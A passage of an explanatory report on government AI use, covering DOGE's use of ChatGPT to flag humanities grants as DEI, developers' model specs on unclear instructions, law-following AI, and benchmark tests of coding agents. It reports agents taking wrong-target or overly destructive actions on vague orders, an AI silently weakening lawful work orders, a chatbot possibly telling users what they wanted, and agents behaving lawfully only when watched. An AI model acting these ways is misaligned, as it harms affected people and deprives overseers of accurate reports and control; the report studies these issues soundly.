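No public evidence links SweetREX to the repeal of any particular regulation. In May 2026, a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register showed whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had put the tool into use, and its public inventory of AI systems does not include SweetREX. Democracy Forward says records it holds confirm that VA used AI to repeal guidance documents, but guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation, and the group does not attribute those repeals to SweetREX.

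The lack of evidence does not mean that officials abandoned the tool. WIRED reported that by July 2026 Langmack described himself as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office. No US law requires agencies to disclose that they used AI to make or repeal a rule, so a repeal that began with a NO in the spreadsheet could look like any other in the Federal Register.

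## The humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

DOGE staff used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help choose which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, exhibitions and archives. More than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million ended in the first days of April 2025. Scholars and their associations sued, and their lawyers obtained the prompt, the answers, internal emails and sworn testimony from four of the officials involved. The public therefore knows much more about this case than about HUD's AI tool, where nobody outside the department can say whether an answer led to the repeal of a regulation. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

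### From the president's order to the prompt

Executive Order 14151 of 20 January 2025 directed agency heads to "terminate, to the maximum extent allowed by law," DEI and "environmental justice" programmes and grants. The order did not define DEI, although a separate order issued the same day against funding "gender ideology" defined that term.

The missing definition mattered because the agency funds the study of history and literature. A "DEI grant" could mean money for a university to run diversity training or money for a historian to write about slavery. One part of the order suggested the first, narrower meaning, because it required agencies to identify grantees funded to provide or advance DEI programmes, services or activities.

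The order was limited to what was "allowed by law", so an official following it would have had to work out which grants NEH could still end under its governing statute. That statute authorises NEH to support work that shows the "diversity and richness" of the country's heritage, and names minority and tribal communities among the examples. It also requires NEH's chairperson to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

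NEH's own staff first reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, without cancelling any. They rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" according to how much it promoted DEI or the other unwanted subjects.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team" met NEH's leaders for the first time. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Nothing in the court record shows that either had read NEH's statute. Before the meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these labels were subjective.

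NEH sent the two men its ratings the next day. Fox marked all the grants that staff had flagged as DEI, according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. He apparently treated "low" ratings the same as "high" ones.

Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT a short summary of each project, taken from a column in NEH's spreadsheet, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. ACLS counts 1,162 summaries submitted this way. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh looked at the applications, the reviews by NEH's staff or the projects' websites, though Cavanaugh testified that he considered the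 summaries thorough.

The test for cancelling a grant became broader on the way from the president's order to the final list.

| Stage | Who applied the test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14151 | Agency heads | Is this a DEI grant, and does the law allow the agency to end it? |
| First review | NEH staff | How far does the project promote DEI or the other listed subjects? |
| Second review | Fox, using ChatGPT | Does the description "relate at all" to DEI? |
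| Final list | Fox and Cavanaugh | Does the grant date from Biden's presidency and fail to fit the new priorities? |

Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they wanted to end not only DEI grants but also grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". The February cost-cutting order behind VA's contract review also covered grants, which gave them some support for this. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, understood the aim as a "clean slate".

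DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept. Most of those were archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants with a DEI label but did not say how many of the labels came from ChatGPT alone. Roughly 400 of the listed grants had no such label, so a "No" from ChatGPT was apparently not enough to save a grant.

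### Projects that ChatGPT labelled as DEI

One grant would have helped a whaling museum plan what visitors would see and do in a new pavilion housing a full-size whale skeleton. The description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT answered that this was "aligned with DEI principles". In a museum's grant application, "inclusive" may mean only that both children and adults can enjoy the exhibition.

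Another grant would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise tapes of Boston Pops concerts broadcast on radio between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT's output described preserving the recordings as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion by "sharing valuable cultural heritage", a standard that almost everything NEH funds would meet.

A third project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI", but did not suggest any connection between the project and DEI.

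Some of the other answers could be right or wrong depending on how DEI is defined. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction after the Civil War, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". McDonald testified that he did not think this grant involved DEI, but Fox testified that it did, because "It's focused on a singular race." In Fox's view, ChatGPT had understood the question correctly. He and McDonald meant different things by DEI, and a written definition could have exposed their disagreement before any notices went out.

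### A broad question or an eager model

The stranger answers have two possible explanations, and they correspond to literal compliance and intent inference.

The first is that ChatGPT took a very broad question literally. Almost any project about people has some relation to diversity or inclusion, and because the question included the words "at all", even a faint relation was enough for a yes. The judge noted that ChatGPT often said yes to descriptions with general references to "history", "culture" or "identity". A careful person given the same question, with no definition and no option to say "unclear", might also have said yes to the whaling museum.

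The second explanation is that ChatGPT worked out what its user wanted and supplied it. McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if the model had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for reasons to call grants DEI. She thought the lack of reasoning in many answers supported this. But this was the judge's conjecture, which nobody tested, and her ruling did not depend on it.

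The plastics answer fits the conjecture better than a literal reading, since even a very loose idea of DEI does not obviously include building codes. But 120 characters is only about 20 words, so the lack of reasoning is weak evidence. Fox did not mention cancelling grants in the prompt, and told the model to respond "factually". ChatGPT also answered no for some projects, including a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss literature about war. Earlier requests could have influenced its answers if Fox used one long conversation rather than a new one for each description, but the opinion does not report which.

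The answers may not all have come from the same prompt. The version of the prompt that ACLS published ends with an instruction, missing from the court's opinion, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the plastics answer contains "This description" and the West Texas answer contains "This initiative". Either ChatGPT did not follow this simple instruction, or Fox added it after collecting some of the answers.

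DOGE could easily have tested both explanations. It could have submitted 100 descriptions, each in a new conversation, once with Fox's question and once with a definition of DEI added. If the broad wording caused the odd answers, the definition should have removed most of them. A third round could have asked whether each project was "unrelated to DEI". A model that tends to agree with its user would probably have answered yes again for many of the same projects. The test would be less informative now because it would probably run on a different model from the one Fox used.

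### Who made the decision

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House or its budget office. He called the message a "time pressure tactic".

McDonald could not easily have known that. An official who hears that the president's circle is impatient will usually hesitate to call the White House and check. An AI agent that acts on reports of what a leader privately wants could be deceived in the same way, since anyone with access to it could invent such a report. This is another reason to give weight to a private wish only if the leader has put it in writing.

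McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He did not know that ChatGPT had written those rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. But he conceded in the same email that, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

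DOGE staff drafted the notices and sent them from an email address outside NEH. They typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom, and McDonald's only role was to let them use his name. In one version, they did not mention DEI. They told recipients that NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations" to further the president's agenda, and cited an executive order about cutting activities that no statute requires. They also claimed that the grant failed to comply with its terms, though nobody had checked. A scholar who wanted to contest the decision could not have learned from this notice that a chatbot had labelled the project, or what the label was.

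Afterwards, the people involved gave conflicting accounts of who had decided to cancel the grants. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and similar ones had not. The director of NEH's research programmes had written to grantees that this was "not an agency decision". The government's lawyers maintained that McDonald had made the decision. The judge concluded that DOGE had made it and that McDonald's name was a "fig leaf".

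The evidence for her conclusion is strong, though NEH's leaders may have had more influence over the exceptions. ACLS describes one exhibit as a spreadsheet in which McDonald and Wolfson recommended "grants to keep". McDonald could also have refused to let his name appear on the notices. DOGE might have gone ahead anyway, but the notices would then have shown who was cancelling the grants.

### Why the cancellations were unlawful

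The judge ruled against the government on three grounds: lack of authority, free speech and equal protection.

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award its grants, with the advice of a council of private citizens. No statute gives DOGE any power over the grants, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". The president's orders could not give DOGE that power either, because an executive order can direct how officials use their existing authority but cannot create new authority. McMahon found support for this in Executive Order 14151, where the phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by law" makes sense only if some law already permits the action.

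The free speech ruling depends on the fact that NEH funds scholars and museums to express their own ideas. The First Amendment does not let officials withdraw that money because they dislike a viewpoint, though a government may promote its own views and Congress may decline to fund an activity. The judge treated DEI as a viewpoint, the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. She also held that officials had unlawfully punished recipients for a perceived association with the Biden administration.

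The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires the government to have an exceptionally good reason for treating people differently by race or religion, and a strong reason for doing so by sex. ChatGPT had classified the West Texas programme as not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". It classified a discussion series about Chinese American veterans of the Second World War and later wars as DEI because the series would recognise their contributions. The judge found that the difference was race. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it classified grants as DEI, and he had used words such as "Indigenous" and "Gay" in his own searches.

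### ChatGPT as the government's instrument

The government suggested in court that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing rather than its own. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and decided how to use the answers. Fox then copied the answers word for word into his lists. He described them as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Courts punish lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI, and the judge compared the government's argument to such a lawyer blaming the chatbot.

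Her rule is that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own under the Constitution. In this case, officials set the test and adopted the results. If an AI agent read the descriptions and sent the notices itself, no official would have adopted the results first, and the opinion does not discuss such a system. The same reasoning should still apply, because officials would have chosen the agent and given it the task, and it would be strange if a government could avoid responsibility by checking its AI less.

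The ruling holds the government as a whole responsible rather than any particular person. The plaintiffs sued Fox, Cavanaugh and NEH's acting chairman in their official capacities, and the judge awarded no damages. Her order requires the government to withdraw the notices and inform the recipients.

### Why a better classifier would not have helped

If ChatGPT had made no mistakes, it would not have labelled the whale skeleton, the concert tapes or the history of plastics as DEI, and every grant it did label would have been for a project that expressed the disfavoured view. DOGE would still have had no authority to cancel the grants. The free speech violation would also have been easier to prove, because officials would have singled out exactly the viewpoint they wanted to stop funding.

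The official's reason matters legally here, even if it rests on a factual mistake. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), which the judge cited, the Supreme Court held that a police officer could sue after his superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was involved in a mayoral candidate's campaign. The humanities grantees were in a similar position, since a mistaken DEI label had the same effect as a correct one.

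The government argued that a class action was impractical because the court would have to examine each project to see whether DOGE had properly called it DEI. The judge replied that the accuracy of the labels did not matter, because the label alone had put a grant on the list. ChatGPT's absurd answers still helped the plaintiffs as evidence that nobody had checked them.

A more accurate model would have helped at VA, where the script marked services that hospitals needed, but the main error at NEH came before ChatGPT received the first description. An AI agent with the same task could have asked at that point who has the power to end a grant that NEH has already awarded, and on what grounds. The judge accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, within the limits of NEH's statute. Under her order, NEH can also still act against existing grants on "lawful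 and individualized grounds".

### What the first record left out

US courts usually review an agency's decision on the administrative record, the documents the agency considered when making it. The government initially produced 27 documents, all from NEH. They contained no explanation of how the grants were selected and nothing about keyword searches or AI.

In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had access to DOGE's files, the judge temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds. But she held that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. She did not know then that ChatGPT had been involved, or how much DOGE had controlled the process.

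In December 2025 Judge McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She rejected the government's argument that the plaintiffs should be limited to that record, ordered a search of DOGE's files, and let the plaintiffs' lawyers question officials under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026, and in February she ordered it to hand over another 96 it had withheld, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. With this evidence the plaintiffs won on the question of authority too. McMahon found that the government had wrongly told the court the first record was complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

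The prompt appears in one of Fox's spreadsheets. If he had kept only the answers, the plaintiffs might have seen odd explanations without learning what question produced them. Other evidence did disappear. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The judge criticised this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

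### The government's arguments and its appeal

The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It argued that an elected administration may run programmes according to its own goals, reward merit and cut waste. The democratic argument for this is good, because elections would mean little if a new government had to keep funding whatever the last one preferred. But the judge found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects, and a project's focus on Black or Jewish history does not show whether it wastes money.

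The government also argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, because the grants are contracts and that court handles contract claims for money. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse an unlawful decision. The Supreme Court had sided with the government on similar questions in two emergency orders about other grants in 2025. McMahon held that those orders did not cover claims based on the Constitution or on a lack of authority.

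She left one claim undecided for this reason. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means made without adequate reasons. The Authors Guild and the writers who sued with it conceded that the Supreme Court's orders appeared to block this claim. The judgment therefore does not settle whether an agency that has proper authority and does not violate the Constitution would act unlawfully merely by relying on a chatbot's one-line answers to a question with an undefined term.

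Other courts are considering some of the same questions. In October 2026, the government repeated its argument about contracts in a dispute over Harvard's research grants, before appeal judges who seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Judges on another appeals court have questioned whether cutting an Illinois organisation's education grants was viewpoint discrimination at all, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict how they will rule.

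The government appealed against the humanities ruling to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. By then, the judge had ordered the government to set aside 2.5 per cent of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win a right to fees. The lawyers had asked for 15 per cent. Her main ruling does not require the government to pay out the grants immediately. If the appeals court decides that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, it could overturn the judgment without considering what DOGE did with ChatGPT.

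## What AI developers tell their models to do with unclear instructions

When Fox asked ChatGPT whether grants related "at all" to DEI, OpenAI already had public rules on how its models should treat unclear wording. Since 2024, the company has published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. When an agency builds an agent on one of these models, the agent follows the developer's approach to filling gaps in an order unless the agency gives it more specific instructions.

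OpenAI's latest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar in substance to the one it replaced. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on rules. Developers in several countries now publish such documents, but little independent guidance exists on how to write them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Google and xAI had published narrower material by 2025. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app mostly concerned harmful answers, and xAI had released the standing prompts for its chatbot, Grok.

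### Wording, purpose and when to ask

Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal wording of instructions, but they also limit how far models may act on inferred intent. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, including the likely wishes of third parties. It must not pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, it can advise a user who is in conflict with a colleague, but it must not write to the colleague on its own initiative.

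The 2026 revision explains both limits in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, which is where they most need it. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may therefore warn users that they might regret a choice, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made.

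Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider the immediate request, the goal behind it and the unstated standards the result should meet, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. If it decides not to do part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly deliver something else. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found that, in practice, Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed clear, lawful work orders in 42.8 per cent of one set of test prompts.

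Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to ask about everything. If a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI allows "a safe guess" with the assumptions stated. OpenAI's 2025 rules for agents are stricter. An agent that is unsure of the user's goals should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. It should lean towards asking before any step with serious consequences if the instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, may contain a mistake, or comes from an unclear source. Anthropic recognises that waiting for an answer on a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working while a question is pending. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

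The 2025 Model Spec also requires the user and the agent to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. OpenAI wants the scope to have a time limit and to be recorded in a form that its platform can check. The agent may not go beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

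According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision made two relevant changes. An agent must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or achieving it indirectly. The requirement to control side effects, which nobody outside OpenAI could previously switch off, is now a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the second change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference because users could already approve most side effects.

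### Where the minister ranks

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own fixed rules come first, then its adjustable "system" rules, then instructions from the "developer" (a customer who builds software on the model), and then those from the user. In a benefits agency, the developer would probably be the IT department or a contractor, and the user would be the official who gives the agent its tasks.

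This ranking does not include the minister. OpenAI wants models to ignore instructions in documents and websites unless someone with authority tells them otherwise, so a ministerial directive that the agent finds in a file carries no authority by default. This protects agents against planted instructions, but it means a minister's order counts only if an official or the contractor passes it on.

OpenAI's ranking also places the contractor above the official. Suppose the contractor has told the agent to give claimants 20 days to answer a letter, and the head of the benefits office tells it to give them 40. The agent should keep to 20 days unless the contractor's instructions let officials change the limit. Anthropic similarly ranks itself first, then "operators" who build products on Claude, then users, although it does not treat this order as strict. An agency can avoid the problem by writing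 the higher-ranking instructions itself. These could put the statute first, the stated purpose of a directive second, and a minister's unwritten wishes last.

### "Tighten eligibility for this benefit"

Suppose an official tells an AI agent to "tighten eligibility for this benefit." The agent can search files, send letters and suspend payments. The benefit has 20,000 recipients, and the law limits it to people with an income below £1,200 a month. The files show 300 recipients above the limit and 2,000 without recent proof of income.

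Neither company discusses such an order, but their general rules lead to much the same result.

| Possible reading | What the agent could do at once | What it should ask about first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the income limit | Draft a proposal and count who would lose the benefit | Whether the official wants a change in the law, since the agent cannot apply a new limit without one |
| Demand more proof from new applicants | Draft a new form | Using the form, and what happens to people who cannot get a document |
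| Recheck current recipients | List the 300 and the 2,000 | Sending the letters |
| Suspend payments until recipients send proof | Count the people affected | Any suspension |

The most defensible first step is to send the official the two lists and ask what "tighten" means. This takes little effort, and nobody loses a payment. An agent that suspended all 2,000 payments would have acted on a harmful guess, and one that quietly lowered the limit to £1,000 would have pursued a goal that the order does not clearly state.

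However, if the agency has already given the agent wide powers, the agent might have no reason to ask. OpenAI accepts that a product's design can set the scope of what an agent may do, and gives the example of a coding assistant that may change a user's code directly because the user has selected automatic changes. An agency could similarly configure its agent to suspend payments whenever proof is missing. The agent could then treat the suspensions as approved, although whoever chose that setting may never have considered this order.

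The rules on side effects also leave the agent to decide whether an action counts as reversible when the agent can undo the action but not its consequences. OpenAI prefers actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people who are not users, so the recipients' interests count. Suspending a payment looks reversible because an agent can restore it in seconds. But a recipient who misses two months' rent may lose their home, and paying the arrears later will not get it back.

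The documents also don't specify how many eligible people an office may wrongly refuse to stop one wrong payment, a policy choice that an AI company has no good basis for making. They don't specify whether the agent should serve the minister's private wish to save money, the stated purpose of the order or the aims of the statute, though "human intent" could mean any of these. Mowshowitz criticises the revised Model Spec because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

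Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models. OpenAI has also published compliance tests, but these cover text-only interactions, and it measures agents' behaviour internally. An agency therefore could not use the public results to check how an agent would handle its letters and payments.

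### Unlawful orders and illegitimate power

The rules are firmer when an order is clearly illegal. OpenAI's fixed rules are meant in part to prevent violations of law, and neither an agency nor an official can override them. The 2026 revision puts more emphasis on this purpose, according to Mowshowitz. If the official told the agent to suspend payments without the notice the statute requires, the agent should refuse.

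A model that objects to an instruction should not go further than refusing it. OpenAI forbids its models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. An agent that discovered another unlawful scheme like Robodebt could tell the official who gave the order, but not the ombudsman. Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Both restrictions are sensible while models make mistakes, because an agent that misread a regulation could otherwise accuse thousands of innocent people. But they also mean an objection may reach only the managers who want the scheme to continue.

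Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the rule of law mostly as one value among several, but one of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. For lesser uses of power, Claude should consider whether people are gaining or using it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic reasons that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, and that AI systems that always obeyed would remove this check.

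If the official added, "Start with the districts that voted against us", both companies' models should refuse. But the official could instead send the same order as a list of postcodes, without giving a reason. An agent would then need election results to see the pattern, and even with them it might find an innocent explanation, such as an old computer system that lost those districts' records.

OpenAI also has "red lines" that bind the company as well as its models. It promises not to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or for "targeted or scaled exclusion", among other things. The second phrase is vague. A lawful reform that removes 5,000 people from a benefit program excludes them at scale, but OpenAI presumably means something closer to persecution.

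The red lines apply "across all deployments", which would include models supplied to governments. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision did not change the red lines. OpenAI's commitment to tell people about the important rules behind its models' behaviour is narrower, covering only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages organisations that build on its models to do the same but does not require it. A claimant dealing with an agency's AI agent would therefore depend on the agency for this information.

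Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. A benefits agency would normally buy a general model, so the constitution should apply. An intelligence agency with a specialised model could not assume that it does. A supplier can also limit use by contract, but the contract binds the customer and does not train the model to refuse.

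### The proposal for law-following AI

Legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that obeying the law should be a design requirement for AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government. Under their proposal, an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law and would refuse illegal actions even when instructed to take them. The agent would have to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper defines AI agents more narrowly than usual, as systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts.

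O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does on companies. Part of their reasoning comes from the law on human agents. An employee who commits fraud for an employer is still responsible for it. According to a passage quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the law of agency assumes this independent duty, which helps to stop principals from profiting by having others break the law for them. An AI agent has no such duty today and does not fear prison, so if it obeys every order, it will do things for its principal that many employees would refuse to do.

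The argument is strongest for governments, because they have powers that private employers lack. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive government power. Human officials can refuse unlawful orders, and some have a duty to object. A government that replaced them with obedient agents would lose that safeguard without repealing any law.

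One objection is that the law itself needs interpretation. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a word such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them first. They call their account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

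This reply deals with the technical half of the objection by showing that an agent can form a view of what a statute means. But when lawyers disagree, someone must still decide whose view counts. In 2009 the Dutch State Advocate called the strict reading of the childcare rules "arguable", so an agent that refused only orders with no arguable legal basis would have applied it. An agent that refused any order with a respectable argument against it would have spared the parents, but it would also block many lawful policies, since opponents can usually find such an argument.

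The proposal's effect also depends on which laws the agent must follow. Robodebt's averaging method conflicted with Australia's social security law, which is neither criminal nor constitutional. An agent trained to refuse only crimes and constitutional violations might have sent the debt notices. Requiring the agent to follow all of administrative law would cover Robodebt, but it would also raise the most disputed questions, such as how much evidence an official needs before making a decision.

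*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that legislators wrote existing laws for people. An action that is harmless when a person takes it may be harmful at the speed and scale of an AI system, and concepts such as criminal intent are hard to apply to software.

Training may also fail to make an agent reliably lawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns of agents that appear to follow the law during tests but break it when supervision is weaker. Agencies therefore have reason to keep checking agents after deploying them, though the same risk applies to any other rule a supplier tries to teach an agent.

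### Should a supplier influence how a government's orders are read?

If an agent refuses to suspend payments because its training leads it to read a statute narrowly, its developer, a private company, has influenced how the state applies the law. Voters can remove the minister but not the company's management. The company can also change its models' behaviour without parliamentary approval. When OpenAI made controlling side effects a default that users can override, the change affected every agency that relied on the Model Spec.

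President Trump put a version of this objection into Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers what models write, not how agents carry out directives, but the same concern would arise if an agent read "tighten eligibility" leniently because its supplier disliked benefit cuts, or harshly because its supplier favoured them.

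OpenAI partly agrees. It does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI a judge of morality "at a very broad level". OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and it expects its models to follow the ranking of instructions even when some people dislike the result. Anthropic gives Claude more room to refuse on ethical grounds, so the democratic objection applies more strongly to Anthropic. Anthropic answers that officials have always been able to refuse, and that this has protected people from their own governments. But officials refuse individually and for different reasons, whereas one supplier's rule could stop the same order in every office that uses its model.

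No supplier can be entirely neutral, because a model with no special rules about government would still fill gaps in an order with habits from its training. But a supplier can make its defaults visible and let agencies replace them. Executive Order 14319 moves in this direction. It tells the White House budget office to let suppliers meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications and system prompt. An elected government has a good claim to override a supplier's default on how long claimants have to reply, but a much weaker claim to remove a rule against breaking the law, since the law binds the government too.

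The Model Spec shows how incomplete this visibility can be. OpenAI says the public version may omit details. The company can also insert system messages that outrank the customer's instructions and that the customer may not know about. Customers may also not receive the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. An agency could therefore have a full record of its own instructions and its agent's actions but lack an instruction from the supplier that affected how the agent interpreted "tighten".

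## Tests of AI agents given incomplete instructions

Developers' rules describe when an agent should ask for clarification, and in 2026 several research groups tested what agents do when instructions are incomplete. Most groups took a task that agents could usually do, removed part of the instruction, and recorded whether the agent guessed, asked or stopped. They mainly chose software tasks because a program can check exactly what the agent changed.

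### Guesses about what to delete

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed of these tests, UnderSpecBench. The test covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches (separate working versions of a program's code), restarting a service or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

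Each task has one complete instruction and 31 variants made by replacing phrases in it. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify its target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. At the vaguest level, an instruction may mention only "the old one" when several objects fit. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same for every wording of a task, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

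After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. The program labels the run "safe" if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more. It labels the run "wrong target" if the agent changed some other object, and "excessive scope" if the agent did something broader or more destructive than necessary, even to the right object. Many runs fail in both ways. A run still counts as safe if the agent picks the right branch by luck, so the score understates how often agents guess.

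The researchers tested three models inside three programs that let a model run commands. All figures in the table are percentages, and the fourth column covers only runs in which the agent acted.

| Program and model | Safe | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
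| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |

The paper's best-known result is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the detailed results support the introduction, which presents it as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. Codex with Codex-5.1-mini acted safely in 15.5 per cent of all runs and crossed a boundary in 32.6 per cent, so it acted in 48.1 per cent, and 32.6 is 67.8 per cent of 48.1.

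DeepSeek-v4 had more safe runs and more boundary crossings than any other model tested, because it acted in 83 per cent of its runs and almost never asked. An office that counted only correctly finished tasks would have chosen it.

Vagueness about the target reduced safety the most. When the instruction named the object precisely, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. At the vaguest level, only 8.6 per cent were safe, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

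Agents also asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but hardly more often when the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent missing a target can easily tell what to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas a large risk doesn't show it which fact is missing. An agent told to "collect overdue fines" could just as easily overlook the limits missing from that instruction.

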